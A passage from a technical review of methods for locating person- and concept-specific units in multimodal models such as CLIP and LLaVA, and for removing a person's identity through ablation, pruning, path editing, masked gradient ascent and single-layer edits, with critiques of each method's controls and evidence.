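The score estimates how much the logit would fall if the unit were set to zero. If a unit has the value 3 and a gradient of 0.2, removing it should lower the logit by about 0.6. A very active unit scores zero if changing it has no effect on the logit, and so does an influential unit that is inactive on this image. One backward pass gives the gradients for all units, which takes far less computation than removing hundreds of thousands of units in turn. But the estimate assumes that the logit changes linearly as the unit's value falls to zero, and Schwettmann and colleagues call it a rough heuristic.

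The decoding step gave readable results, with English words of three letters or more making up at least seven of the ten most likely tokens, for about half of the top-scoring units. One unit in layer 14 responded to horses in pictures and promoted "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden".

To test whether the captions depended on these units, the researchers removed them in order of score and measured the probability of the noun. Removing the top 6,400 lowered it by 80% on average, while removing 6,400 random units from the same layers left it largely unchanged. This is strong evidence that the ranking finds units that matter. It does not show that any single horse unit is indispensable, because 6,400 is about 1.4% of GPT-J's MLP units. The researchers also ranked the units separately for each image and tested them on that same image, but removing a person from a model requires finding units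 that also matter for new images of that person.

People's names cause a further problem because the method traces one token at a time. The first token of "Jennifer Aniston" may well be "Jennifer", which she shares with Jennifer Lopez, so a search that starts from it could find units that help to write a common first name. It would be safer to also trace the surname and the answers to other questions about her.

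### A second score, and different units

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, proposed a score that needs no gradient. For a unit with activation o at the last token and output vector w, its contribution to the word t is

s = o · (w · vₜ)

where vₜ is the vector that the model uses to score t. This is simply the amount that the unit adds directly to the word's logit. It leaves out whatever the unit does by influencing later layers. Direct contributions were negligible in the CLIP encoder that Gandelsman and colleagues studied. They are a more sensible measure at the end of a language model, where late units do write to the output, but a score based on them will still miss any unit that recognises something early and leaves the writing to others.

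Pan and colleagues compared their score with Schwettmann and colleagues' gradient method on LLaVA and InstructBLIP, another early multimodal LLM. For a picture of a church, the two methods' top three units in LLaVA did not overlap. The three from Pan and colleagues' method were in layers 31, 34 and 39, and promoted words such as "church", "religious" and "Bishop". The three from the gradient method were in layers 9, 20 and 24, and promoted fragments such as "dex" and "igung".

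Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that their method is more precise, and on average over 1,000 images, the words from their units were closer in meaning to the nouns in the captions. However, the comparison favours their score, because the score selects units by the words they promote and the comparison evaluates them by those same words. A unit in layer 9 that responds to steeples could be essential to the answer and still do badly on this test.

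To check whether different pictures of the same thing produce the same units, they took five images with the same noun and counted how many of the top 100 units were common to all five. The share was over 20% in LLaVA and mostly over 40% in InstructBLIP. With the gradient method, it was mainly under 10% and under 30%, respectively. Even with the better of the two scores, most of the top units for one image in LLaVA may not be shared by the other four, so a search for a person's units should combine many photographs.

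Finally, they added random noise to the output weights of the top five units for a word. In their example, LLaVA had described a tree with branches and leaves against a blue sky. Noise in five random units left the caption unchanged. Noise in the five "sky" units produced a fluent caption that didn't mention the sky, but noise in the five "branches" units produced gibberish. Checking whether a name has disappeared is therefore not enough to test an edit, because the name would also disappear if the model could no longer write a sentence.

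In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Pan and colleagues' score to test whether a model uses the same units for a typed name as for a picture. They asked each question about a person or thing in three forms: with the name and no image, with an image and a phrase like "the person in the photo", and with both the image and the name. In InstructBLIP, the top units for the typed name and for the image had an overlap of about 0.02, where 1 would mean identical lists. When the question included both, the list was almost the same as for the image alone (an overlap of 0.93). In Qwen-VL, the overlap between name and image was about 0.3.

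Some of this difference may come from the wording of the questions, and comparing two typed versions of the same question would help to show how much. Still, an overlap of 0.02 is so low that a search using only photographs of Halle Berry would probably miss most of the units InstructBLIP uses when someone types her name. This does not conflict with OpenAI's finding that single units in CLIP respond to both faces and written names. Those units are in an image encoder, which processes a written name as an image, while Fu and colleagues looked only at the language model.

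### Responding to a concept and mattering to the answer

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, surveyed all 352,256 MLP units in the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They ran 23,000 images with detailed descriptions through the model and, for each unit, kept the 50 examples that activated it most. They checked whether the unit had responded to image tokens, text tokens, both or neither in each example. If more than 80% of a unit's examples were of one kind, its type was fairly clear.

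| Type of unit | Responds strongly to | Share of units with a clear type |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Image tokens only | 5.4% |
| Text | Text tokens only | 14.2% |
| Multimodal | Both | 5.5% |
| Unknown | Neither | 5.7% |

The remaining units, about 69%, had no clear type. Visual and text units were most common in the early and middle layers, and multimodal ones in the later layers. A multimodal unit usually responded to the same thing in both forms, such as doughnuts in the picture and the word "doughnuts" in the description. Multimodal units are therefore the natural candidates for concept neurons, although the survey did not cover units for people.

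The researchers also had GPT-4o describe what each unit responds to, and tested each description by using it to predict the unit's activations. The correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.16 for visual units and about 0.24 for text and multimodal ones, even though the sample included only units with a clear type. A description like "things related to lamps" therefore leaves most of a unit's behaviour unexplained.

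The unknown units hardly respond to anything, but removing them still makes LLaVA less accurate, so a unit's response is not a good guide to its importance. Xu and colleagues removed the 14.6% of units most likely to be of this type, and accuracy on questions about images fell from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of random units lowered it to 54.3%, so the unknown units matter less than average.

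The opposite mistake is more likely in a search for a person. A unit may respond strongly to Halle Berry while the answer depends on other units. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an example from earlier work on text-only models, in which researchers selected units by comparing their activity in two conditions, a technique borrowed from brain imaging. They showed that language tasks depended on the units they had selected for language, but had mixed results when they extended the approach to reasoning.

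Papers also differ in what they mean by "activated". *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) calls a unit activated if removing it significantly changes the model's internal representation, whereas most other work uses the word for a unit whose value is high.

### Testing units for 25 cultures

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, separated what a unit responds to from how it affects the model's answers more carefully than most studies. They used multiple-choice questions about pictures from around the world, such as one about an Indian sesame sweet, and divided them into 25 cultural groups by country and language. They used English translations throughout to avoid mistaking units that respond to a language, such as Hindi, for units that respond to a culture.

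They used about half of the questions (5,178) to select units and the other half (5,196) to test them. From the first half they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly, and counted how often each unit in the language model's MLP blocks was positive for each group. They then selected 1% of the units for each group, using four different rules:

- Activation probability (LAP) takes the units that are positive most often for the group.
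- Entropy (LAPE) looks for units whose activity is concentrated in a few groups, and then takes the ones most active for the group in question.
- Mean difference (MAD) takes the units whose activity for the group is furthest from their average over all groups.
- Contrastive margin (ConAct), which is the paper's own rule, takes the units whose activity for the group is furthest above that for the next most active group.

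The last two rules can disagree. Suppose a unit is positive on 30% of tokens for Japan, 28% for South Korea and 5% for everywhere else. Its rate for Japan is far above its average, so MAD would give it a high score, but ConAct would give it a low one because its margin over South Korea is only two points. For a person, the equivalent of ConAct would measure the unit's margin over the most similar person, such as another actress with the same features.

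The researchers then set the selected units to zero and measured accuracy on the group the units came from and on all other groups. As a control, they also removed a random 1% of units. The table gives the change in accuracy with ConAct, in percentage points.

| Model | Random units | Units selected for the same group | Units selected for other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −0.19 | −5.52 | −0.64 |
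| Pangea-7B | +1.02 | −4.33 | −0.72 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | −0.50 | −1.39 | −0.63 |

In the first two models, the effect is specific but not large. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about 60% of the questions correctly for a typical group, and it still answered well over half correctly with around 5,300 units removed. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. In LLaVA, removing units had little effect on any group. The results for individual groups are also noisy, since some had only about 100 test questions. In a separate analysis of the Indian groups, removing the units for Marathi questions raised accuracy on those questions by four points, or about four questions.

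In LLaVA, the entropy rule selected units that matter to the model in general. Removing the units it selected for a group lowered accuracy on that group's questions by 4.43 points, the largest drop of any rule. But removing units it had selected for other groups lowered accuracy by 4.44 points. Without the comparison with other groups, Zhao and colleagues would have concluded that the entropy rule was the best one for LLaVA.

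The random control is weaker. Zhao and colleagues drew the random units from all layers, while the selected ones cluster in certain layers, and removing units may do more damage in some layers than in others. Random units are also likely to be less active. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the units that were positive most often changed about 17% of answers, whichever group they came from, compared with under 5% for random units. Removing a selected set can therefore have a larger effect than removing a random one just because the selected units are more active.

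### Controls for a claim about one person

Suppose LLaVA-1.5 no longer names Halle Berry after someone removes the 500 units that rank highest on photographs of her. This result alone does not show that those units are the ones for her, because it could have other explanations. Each control below addresses a different one.

| Control | Explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| Remove 500 random units from the same layers, with similar activity | Removing any 500 busy units would have done the same |
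| Test on photographs that played no part in the selection | The units respond to those pictures, or to their settings |
| Ask about other people, and remove other people's units | The units serve faces, actresses or names in general |
| Ask for ordinary descriptions of images | The model can no longer write properly |
| Select the units again by a different method | The list reflects the scoring rule |

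Random controls sometimes have large effects. Venhoff and colleagues took questions that LLaVA-type models got wrong when given a picture, but that the original language models got right when given the name. They copied the outputs of early MLP layers from the language model into the multimodal one, at the position their analysis identified as best. This corrected 35% of the answers on average. Copying the outputs to a random position corrected 16%, so almost half of the improvement did not depend on the position.

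The photographs used to test the units should come from different occasions than the ones used to find them. Two pictures of an actress at the same film premiere share a dress, a hairstyle and a background, so they hardly test whether the units respond to the woman herself. The choice of people to compare her with matters just as much. If they are all footballers, a unit that responds to any actress would pass the test.

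Selecting units with a second method is the control that researchers most easily skip, and its result can be hard to interpret. If two methods with different assumptions pick mostly the same units, the list is much more credible. If they pick different units, as Pan and colleagues' and Schwettmann and colleagues' scores did for the church, the next step is to remove each set separately. If removing only one of the sets affects naming, the other contains units that respond to the person but don't affect the answer. If removing either set stops the model from naming the person, both may be stages in the same process, with early units recognising the face and late units producing the name. Removing only the late units would then leave recognition in place.

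## Removing or editing the selected units

Once a search has produced a ranked list of a person's units, researchers can hold those units at a fixed value while the model runs, delete them, or delete them and then retrain them. They can also change selected weights or a whole layer instead of individual units. Methods that retrain something have had the largest effects on recognition. Those effects are weaker evidence about concept neurons, because training a model to fail on pictures of Halle Berry can succeed whether or not the model has a Halle Berry neuron.

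### Setting a unit to zero or to its average

An MLP unit with activation z and output vector w adds z·w to the running vector. Zero ablation sets z to 0, which removes the whole contribution. Mean ablation replaces z with z̄, its average over a collection of images. The unit then adds the same vector, z̄·w, for every image, so later layers lose only the information in how z varies.

Suppose a unit has a value of about 5 on most images and 7 on pictures of Halle Berry. Mean ablation lowers it by about 2 on her pictures and barely changes it on others. Zero ablation lowers it by 7 on her pictures and by 5 on everything else, and the later layers have never received a 0 from this unit. If the model then fails to name her, general disruption could be the reason. An ideal Halle Berry neuron would stay close to zero except on pictures of her, so the two methods would give nearly the same result.

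The images used to compute the average should include few pictures of Halle Berry. If half of them showed her, the average would be 6, and the unit would add a weak version of its Halle Berry signal to every image.

Gandelsman and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing units' effects with averages, while Zhao and colleagues set their culture units to zero. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) cites earlier research on text-only models in which mean ablation identified units that affected a model's confidence rather than directly changing its predictions. A test that records only whether the model says "Halle Berry" could miss such a unit, so it is worth also recording the probability of the name.

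Both kinds of ablation last only while the code that applies them is running. Pruning makes zero ablation permanent by setting the unit's weights to zero. To make mean ablation permanent, an engineer would prune the unit and add the constant z̄·w to the layer's output. Both edits become part of the model file, although further training may restore what the unit did.

### Pruning by comparing pictures with text

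*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* presents a pruning method, MANU, to address a common failure of unlearning methods borrowed from text-only models, which often work on questions with a picture but leave the answers to typed questions intact. MANU's developers suspected that the two kinds of question activate different units, so they designed a score that compares a unit's activity on each.

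For a unit and a set of questions D, let the subscript m stand for questions with a picture (and some text) and t for questions with text only. Four terms make up the unit's importance:

- The absolute term is |A_m − A_t| / (A_m + A_t + ε), where A is the average size of the activation, ignoring its sign.
- The frequency term is |N_m − N_t| / (N_m + N_t + ε), where N is the number of questions on which the activation exceeds a threshold.
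- The root mean square term is √(|Q_m − Q_t| / (Q_m + Q_t + ε)), where Q is the sum of the squared activations.
- The variance term measures how widely the activations vary within each kind of question, and adds the two spreads together.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. MANU adds up the four terms to get I(D), once for the forget set and once for the retain set, and takes the ratio:

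S = I(forget) / (I(retain) + ε)

It then prunes the units with the highest ratios, usually the top 2%, from the MLP blocks of both the language model and the image encoder, without retraining.

The first three terms measure a difference between the two kinds of question, which is a strange thing to look for in a concept neuron. A Halle Berry neuron that responds equally to her photograph and her typed name would show no such difference. On ten questions with a photograph and ten without, it might average 4, pass the threshold every time, and have a variance of 0.5 in both sets. A unit that responds only to the photographs would show a difference, because it might average 4 with a variance of 1 on those questions but not respond to her typed name.

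| Term | Halle Berry neuron | Photograph-only unit |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | (4 − 4)/8 = 0 | (4 − 0)/4 = 1 |
| Frequency | (10 − 10)/20 = 0 | (10 − 0)/10 = 1 |
| Root mean square | √((165 − 165)/330) = 0 | √((170 − 0)/170) = 1 |
| Variance | About 1 | 1 |
| Total | About 1 | 4 |

If both units total 0.5 on the retain set, the Halle Berry neuron has a ratio of about 2 and the photograph-only unit has a ratio of 8. MANU would prune the photograph-only unit first and might never prune the Halle Berry neuron.

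The Halle Berry neuron also benefits less than it should from being silent for everyone else. The absolute and root mean square terms are relative, so they can be large for a unit that hardly fires. If the neuron averages 0.02 on photographs of other people and 0.01 on their typed names, and ε is negligible, its absolute term for them is 0.01/0.03, or 0.33, which raises the denominator and lowers the ratio.

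The formulas work differently in the image encoder because typed questions don't pass through it. If the missing activations count as zero, any unit that fires on pictures scores about 1 on the first three terms, whoever is in the picture. The ratio is then roughly (3 + V_f)/(3 + V_r), where V_f and V_r are the variance terms for the forget and retain sets. With V_f = 1 and V_r = 0.1, the ratio is 4/3.1, or about 1.3. A unit like CLIP's Trump neuron would therefore stand out much less than it should.

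MANU can still be useful. Fu and colleagues found that InstructBLIP uses almost entirely different units for a typed name and for a picture, and in a model like that, most of the units worth removing would favour one kind of question. But MANU's results are poor evidence about concept neurons in the strict sense, because MANU is least likely to prune those units.

Its developers tested it on MLLMU-Bench. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, averaged over questions with and without a picture, when the task was to forget 50 of the benchmark's 500 invented people.

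| Model | Units pruned | People to forget | Other invented people | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 49.15% | 46.68% | 51.80% |
| | 2% | 38.36% | 44.89% | 48.02% |
| | 5% | 37.79% | 41.60% | 45.04% |
| | 10% | 34.81% | 34.22% | 43.10% |
| Idefics2-8B | None | 54.48% | 47.52% | 52.75% |
| | 2% | 36.49% | 43.95% | 50.81% |
| | 5% | 35.11% | 39.63% | 49.10% |
| | 10% | 30.24% | 35.77% | 48.87% |

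Pruning 2% of the units had a fairly specific effect. LLaVA's score fell by 10.8 points on the people it was meant to forget and by 1.8 points on the other invented people. The effect carried over to new poses and reworded questions, where accuracy fell from 47.41% to 37.24%. Results were similar with 25 people to forget (51.70% to 41.25%) and with 75 (51.87% to 42.05%).

Pruning more units mostly hurt performance on the people the model was meant to keep recognising. In LLaVA, raising the share of units pruned from 2% to 10% lowered scores by another 3.6 points for the people to forget and another 10.7 points for the people to keep. At 10%, the model did about equally badly on both groups.

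Even the 2% amounts to about 9,000 units in LLaVA-1.5-7B, or 180 for each person to forget. The models also retained much of their knowledge of these people. In the fill-in-the-blank test, where lucky guesses are rarer, LLaVA's accuracy on them fell from 26.97% to 19.44%, so it still filled in over 70% as many blanks correctly as before. Idefics2's accuracy fell from 46.55% to 29.98%.

The comparison also included gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the right answers less likely. With 75 people to forget, it lowered LLaVA's accuracy on them to 40.93%, slightly further than MANU did. But it also lowered accuracy on real celebrities from 51.80% to 40.36%, while MANU lowered it only to 50.42%. Instructing the model not to give personal information had almost no effect. The comparison did not include pruning the same number of random units. Results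 on the retain set partly make up for this, since random damage should lower accuracy about equally on the people to be forgotten and those in the retain set.

### Editing a path of units

MANU scores each unit on its own. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that this misses how information passes from one layer to the next. Its method, MIP-Editor, finds one path through the language model and another through the image encoder. Each path is a set of units from successive layers that influence the answer together.

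In the language model it uses integrated gradients, which avoid the main weakness of Schwettmann and colleagues' score, its reliance on the gradient at a single point. Suppose a unit's gradient is 0.2 at its normal value of 3, but 0.4 when the value is 2 and 0.6 when it is 1. The simpler score would be 0.6, which is too low. Averaging the three gradients gives 0.4, and a score of 1.2. MIP-Editor does this for all the units on a path at once, scaling them up together from near zero in m steps:

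score = Σⱼ vⱼ · Σₖ Σₗ ∂F(k/m · v) / ∂vₗ

Here v is the list of the units' normal values, vⱼ is the value of the unit in layer j, k is the step number, and F is the probability of the right answer.

In the image encoder, the method replaces F with the logarithm of the probability and squares each gradient. The result estimates Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the answer is to a unit. Squaring removes the sign, so a unit that makes the right answer less likely counts as much as one that makes it more likely. Li and colleagues chose this estimate because image encoders contain much redundant and correlated information.

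LLaVA's language model has 11,008 units in each of 32 layers, which gives 11,008³² paths of one unit per layer, too many to test. MIP-Editor therefore searches greedily. It picks the best unit in the first layer, then the unit in the second layer that gives the best score together with the first, and so on. This still takes a lot of computation, about 350,000 comparisons, and it can miss the best path if one of that path's early units doesn't score highest at its step.

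There is some evidence that the paths matter. Li and colleagues kept only the top-ranked units in each layer of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a smaller model, and set the rest to zero. When they chose the units by path search, the model's answers began to improve above 32 units per layer and were best at about 512. When they ranked the units one by one, the model needed about 8,000 to do nearly as well.

After finding the paths, the method sets their units to zero and then retrains those same units, with everything else frozen. The retraining uses representation misdirection. For each question about a person to forget, let h be the vector that the original model produces at a chosen layer. The method picks a random direction u, a vector of length 1, and sets a target of the same general size as h:

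target = λ‖h‖u

Training pushes the edited model's vector towards this target. For questions about other people, it pushes the vector towards what the original model produced. So the units remain in the model after training, and their new function is partly to scramble its response to the people on the list.

The results look dramatic. With 25 invented people to forget, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on questions with a picture fell from 39.20% to 4.80%, and on typed questions from 49.60% to 9.60%. LLaVA-1.5-7B changed less, from 56.80% to 38.40% and from 50.40% to 36.80%. (Li and colleagues also ran MANU on LLaVA, where it had much less effect than its developers had reported.)

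But 4.80% is too low to be a sign of forgetting, because random guessing on these multiple-choice questions would score higher unless each had more than 20 options. Either the edited model systematically picks wrong answers or it often fails to give a usable answer. Its accuracy on the other invented people rose from 37.72% to 58.19%. Training on the retain set probably explains this increase, which could easily hide damage that the edit did to what the model had learned before.

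One published example shows that the edit can scramble a model's description of the scene as well as the person's identity. It comes from CLEAR, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with generated portraits. The picture shows an author called Hina Ameen holding a book in a rocky landscape. The edited model gave her another name and described her as holding a map in a lush meadow.

Li and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts left out. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on questions with a picture.

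| Version | People to forget | Other invented people |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.20% | 37.72% |
| Full method | 4.80% | 58.19% |
| Path in the language model only | 36.00% | 31.60% |
| Path in the image encoder only | 32.00% | 33.46% |
| Pruning without misdirection | 43.60% | 46.00% |
| Misdirection of the whole model, without pruning | 8.00% | 14.65% |
| Units chosen by activation instead of by path | 2.40% | 2.11% |

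The row for pruning without misdirection is the most important one for concept neurons. Deleting the selected units did not lower accuracy on the people to forget. Both scores rose, which is odd because removing units should not teach the model anything. Small differences in this table therefore probably mean little. Still, almost all of the forgetting seems to depend on the retraining.

The method also did less well on CLEAR, where Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on the people it was meant to remember fell from 73.42% to 24.05%. Li and colleagues treat their CLEAR results as supplementary because small changes to the training settings can make models collapse on that benchmark.

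### Changing selected weights

In *MMUnlearner*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead aim to stop the model from recognising a person in pictures while preserving its ability to answer typed questions about them. Shown a photograph of Halle Berry, an edited model should fail to say where she was born, but it should still answer correctly when a typed question names her. This would suit a developer who wants to protect strangers on the street from being identified, but not one handling an erasure request, because the method is designed to keep the facts about the person in the model.

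The method works on individual weights. Each MLP unit in LLaVA's language model has over 12,000 incoming and outgoing weights. If a unit responds to both the face and the typed name, pruning it removes both responses, while changing some of its weights could in principle weaken one and keep the other.

Huo and colleagues start from gradient ascent on pictures of the people to forget, combined with ordinary training on pictures of the people to keep. The two often pull the same weight in opposite directions, so they restrict the gradient ascent with a mask. For each weight, they compute the square of the loss's gradient in the original model, another estimate of Fisher information. They do this for two sets of questions:

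- T, the target set, contains questions with pictures of the people to forget.
- P, the set to protect, contains typed questions about those same people, and both kinds of question about everybody else.

The mask lets gradient ascent change a weight only if its squared gradient on T is at least as large as on P. For example, a weight with a squared gradient of 0.04 on T can change if its squared gradient on P is 0.01 but not if it is 0.09, even though in both cases it matters just as much for recognising the people to forget.

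On MLLMU-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 31.2% on questions with pictures of the people to be forgotten, and from 38.4% to 34.2% on typed questions about them. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 55.2% to 44.0% on the picture questions and from 55.0% to 54.4% on the typed ones. On pictures of other people, accuracy fell by one point in LLaVA and stayed at 56.0% in Qwen2-VL.

MMUnlearner's advantage over simpler methods was mostly in what the model kept. In Qwen2-VL, accuracy on pictures of the people to forget was 44.0% with MMUnlearner and 45.6% with the best alternative, but the alternative reduced accuracy on pictures of other people to 35.9%. At least for invented people, the mask separates what a model can do with a face from what it knows about the name, but only partly, since Qwen2-VL still answered 44% of the picture questions about the people to forget correctly.

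### Changing one layer

In *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2025) present SLUG, a method that changes a single layer in a single direction. They tested it on real celebrities, which makes it more relevant to concept neurons from pretraining.

For CLIP, they collected between 1,000 and 6,000 captioned pictures of the person, along with about 7,900 other captioned pictures. The forget loss measures how dissimilar the person's pictures are to their captions, and the retain loss is CLIP's normal training loss on the other pictures. Cai and colleagues compute the gradients of both losses once and give each layer two scores:

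importance = ‖gradient of forget loss‖ / ‖weights‖

alignment = cosine of the angle between the two gradients

A layer with high importance needs only a small relative change to separate the person's pictures from the name. If the layer also has low alignment, this change should do little harm to other pictures. SLUG shortlists the layers that no other layer beats on both scores. It moves each one along its forget gradient, in the direction that makes the person's pictures and name less similar, and uses a ten-step binary search to find how far to move it. It then keeps the layer that gives the lowest naming accuracy for the person with the least damage elsewhere.

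The main example is Elon Musk. In CLIP ViT-B-16, the method selected an attention matrix in block 9 of the image encoder, the one that turns the attention heads' output into an update to the running vector. After the edit, the similarity between Musk's picture and his name dropped sharply, while the scores for other celebrities changed only slightly. A search limited to MLP units would have excluded this matrix.

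The best layer to edit varied by model. In ViT-L-14 it was an MLP layer near the end of the image encoder, and in EVA01-g-14, the largest model, it was in the text encoder. Editing the text encoder doesn't change the vector for any photograph of Musk, so CLIP can still match two pictures of him as well as before, even though it can no longer connect his face with his name.

In a comparison of several methods on CLIP, SLUG reduced the model's accuracy in naming the chosen celebrities from 73.05% to 0%, and the correct name no longer appeared among its top five guesses. Accuracy on other celebrities fell from 61.38% to 58.32%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 60.12% to 59.96%.

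This success doesn't show that a celebrity's identity is stored in the chosen layer. Naming accuracy also fell to 0% when Cai and colleagues changed a randomly chosen layer, and when they changed all the layers at once. ImageNet accuracy fell to 33.38% with the random layer, but was 59.70% with all the layers, almost the same as with SLUG. Many changes can stop a model from linking a face to a name, and the choice of layer mainly affects which other abilities are damaged.

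Removing a concept can also damage the concepts that make it up. Cai and colleagues applied SLUG to the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to remove "avocado chair". The edited generator had trouble with both avocados and chairs. Since CLIP represents most people by combining units for related things, an edit aimed at Mike Pence might have similar side effects.

LLaVA-1.5-7B takes its image encoder from CLIP, so the same method works there. Cai and colleagues edited the encoder separately for ten celebrities and tested each edit on 100 pictures, asking for the name of the person in the image. Correct answers fell from 99.5% to 2.8% on average. After the edit for Taylor Swift, LLaVA described her as a "woman" and could still identify other female celebrities. Scores on general tests of visual ability also fell somewhat. On MME's perception test, for example, the average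 score dropped from 1,481 to 1,296.

These are the strongest naming results for real people among the methods covered here, but they come from a single question. Typed questions about Taylor Swift should get the same answers as before, because the edit changes only the image encoder. Cai and colleagues say that they cannot claim to have completely erased anyone and that hostile prompts could bring the information back.

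### Too few units, and the wrong ones

Removing a few units often has no effect. Li and colleagues found this when they pruned without retraining, and Schwettmann and colleagues had to remove thousands of units to suppress an ordinary noun. Researchers who keep removing units until the model stops producing the person's name may find that it no longer works.

Lu and colleagues ranked units in LLaVA-1.5-7B by their average activation on 300 pictures from each of ten categories, such as dogs, cars and cups, using the same request to describe the object. In InstructBLIP, they ranked units by activation multiplied by the size of the gradient. They then set more and more of the top units to zero until the model failed, to measure how easily this happens.

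Lu and colleagues tracked two measures. Perplexity shows how well the edited model still predicts text, and it rises when the language breaks down. The CLIP score shows how well the description fits the picture, and they treated anything below about 22 as no better than a random match. If the CLIP score drops while perplexity stays low, the model is writing fluent sentences about things that aren't in the picture.

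| Part of the model | Removed in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Removed in InstructBLIP-7B | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP units in the language model | 5 units | 1,200 to 10,600 units | Language |
| Image encoder | 17% to 30% | 8% to 26% | Fit between picture and description |
| Module between the two | 61% to 97% | 0.33% to 1.63% | Fit between picture and description |

Removing five of LLaVA's 352,256 units was enough to break the model. The five were the same for all ten categories, with three in the second layer and two in the second-to-last. On pictures of cars, perplexity rose from 2.26 to about 8,560, and the model produced empty or repetitive output. It also failed on typed questions. Removing five random units made almost no difference.

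Before the collapse, as Lu and colleagues removed the first four units, perplexity stayed steady, but the CLIP score was already falling, from 31 to 21, and nonsense words began to appear in the descriptions. At that point, someone checking only for a celebrity's name could have concluded that they had found the units specific to her.

The five units are presumably active for almost every input, so a good selection rule should exclude them. MANU pruned thousands of units from LLaVA without destroying it, which suggests that dividing by activity on the retain set does exclude such units. Ranking by activation alone does not, which may be why accuracy fell to about 2% for everyone when Li and colleagues chose units that way.

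Zero ablation may also make the five units look more important than they are. They have some of the largest activations in the model, so setting them to zero is a bigger change than zeroing almost any other unit. If LLaVA still worked with them set to their average values instead, that would mean later layers need only a roughly constant input from them. Lu and colleagues did not report that test.

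Image encoders are far more robust. Lu and colleagues had to remove between 17,500 and 30,000 units from LLaVA's encoder before the model's descriptions stopped fitting the pictures. Pruning the encoder is therefore safer, since mistakes there are less likely to destroy the model's language. But this result doesn't show how many units to remove for one person, because the researchers ranked units by their general activity on objects. A model that can no longer tell two actresses apart may also still describe both as a woman in a red dress, which would get a good CLIP score.

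A sensible way to choose how many units to remove is to remove them in small steps and measure, at each step, how well the model names the person, names similar people, and gives ordinary descriptions. If her name disappears well before anything else changes, the units are probably specific to naming her. If all three decline together, as they nearly did in LLaVA when MANU went from 2% to 10%, removing more units from the same list will mainly make the model worse.

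## Why a person can remain identifiable when the units are gone

The direct way to find out whether CLIP needs a person neuron is to switch one off and test the model again. For the Trump neuron, a researcher would measure how often CLIP still picks Trump's name from a list, how well its image vectors can still be used to match two photographs of him, and how well a newly trained probe can tell his pictures from other people's. A limited search found no published study that does this for any person.

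Some studies come close to testing whether a model still recognises a person after losing the neuron for that person, but Goh and colleagues changed single units only for emotion words, Gandelsman and colleagues tested on ImageNet, and Cai and colleagues changed the weights of a whole layer. The answer therefore has to be inferred from arithmetic and from other kinds of network. Most of that evidence suggests that the model would often still recognise the person.

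### When the right name still has the highest score

CLIP names a person by choosing the highest-scoring name on a list, so an ablation changes the answer only if another name then scores higher than the correct one. Suppose a photograph of Halle Berry scores 0.31 for her name and 0.20 for the runner-up, Julia Roberts. (The numbers here and in the next example are invented.) Switching off a Halle Berry neuron lowers Berry's score to 0.23 and leaves Roberts's at 0.20. The neuron clearly mattered, since Berry's score fell by about a quarter, but CLIP still names her.

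Removing the units would have a slightly more visible effect on the probability of the right name. CLIP multiplies its similarity scores by about 100 before converting them to probabilities. If Berry and Roberts were the only two candidates, the probability of "Halle Berry" would fall from 99.998% to 95.3%.

Removing the unit may also lower the runner-up's score, because a person neuron often responds weakly to lookalikes and associates. If Roberts's score also fell, to 0.17, Berry would lead by 0.06 instead of 0.03. Removing a unit changes the answer only if the unit contributes much more to the right name's score than to the runner-up's.

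The choice of list could also reverse the result. If a longer list included a third actress with a score of 0.24, the same edit would appear to have worked. Caption wording matters in a similar way. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022), which presents a method for inferring whether somebody's pictures were in the training data, tries several caption templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the name. By default, it counts a success if at least one template produces the right name, so an ablation has to push the name out of first place for every template.

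### A thousand weak units

The second reason a person can remain identifiable is that many units may each carry a little information about her. A unit's separability, d, is the difference between its average activation on her pictures and on other people's, divided by the standard deviation within each group. If the activations follow bell curves, a threshold halfway between the two averages misclassifies 44% of pictures when d is 0.3, barely better than guessing, and 2.3% when d is 4.

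If the units vary independently of one another, the best weighted sum of their activations has a separability of

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

A thousand units with a d of 0.3 each give a combined d of √(1,000 × 0.09) = √90, or about 9.5. Adding a good person neuron, with a d of 4, raises the total only to √(90 + 16), or about 10.3. Removing that neuron returns the total to 9.5 and raises the error rate from roughly one picture in eight million to one in a million. Someone inspecting the units one at a time would notice the person neuron immediately and find nothing interesting about the other thousand.

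This depends heavily on the units being independent. Two units are correlated if they tend to rise and fall together among pictures of the same person, for example because both respond to bright lighting. If every pair of the n weak units has the same correlation ρ, their combined separability is

D = d√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to the thousand weak units, and assumes that the strong unit is independent of them.

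| Correlation between weak units | D with the strong unit | D without it | Errors with it | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 9.5 | 0.00001% | 0.0001% |
| 0.01 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 7.6% |
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 2.0% | 31.8% |

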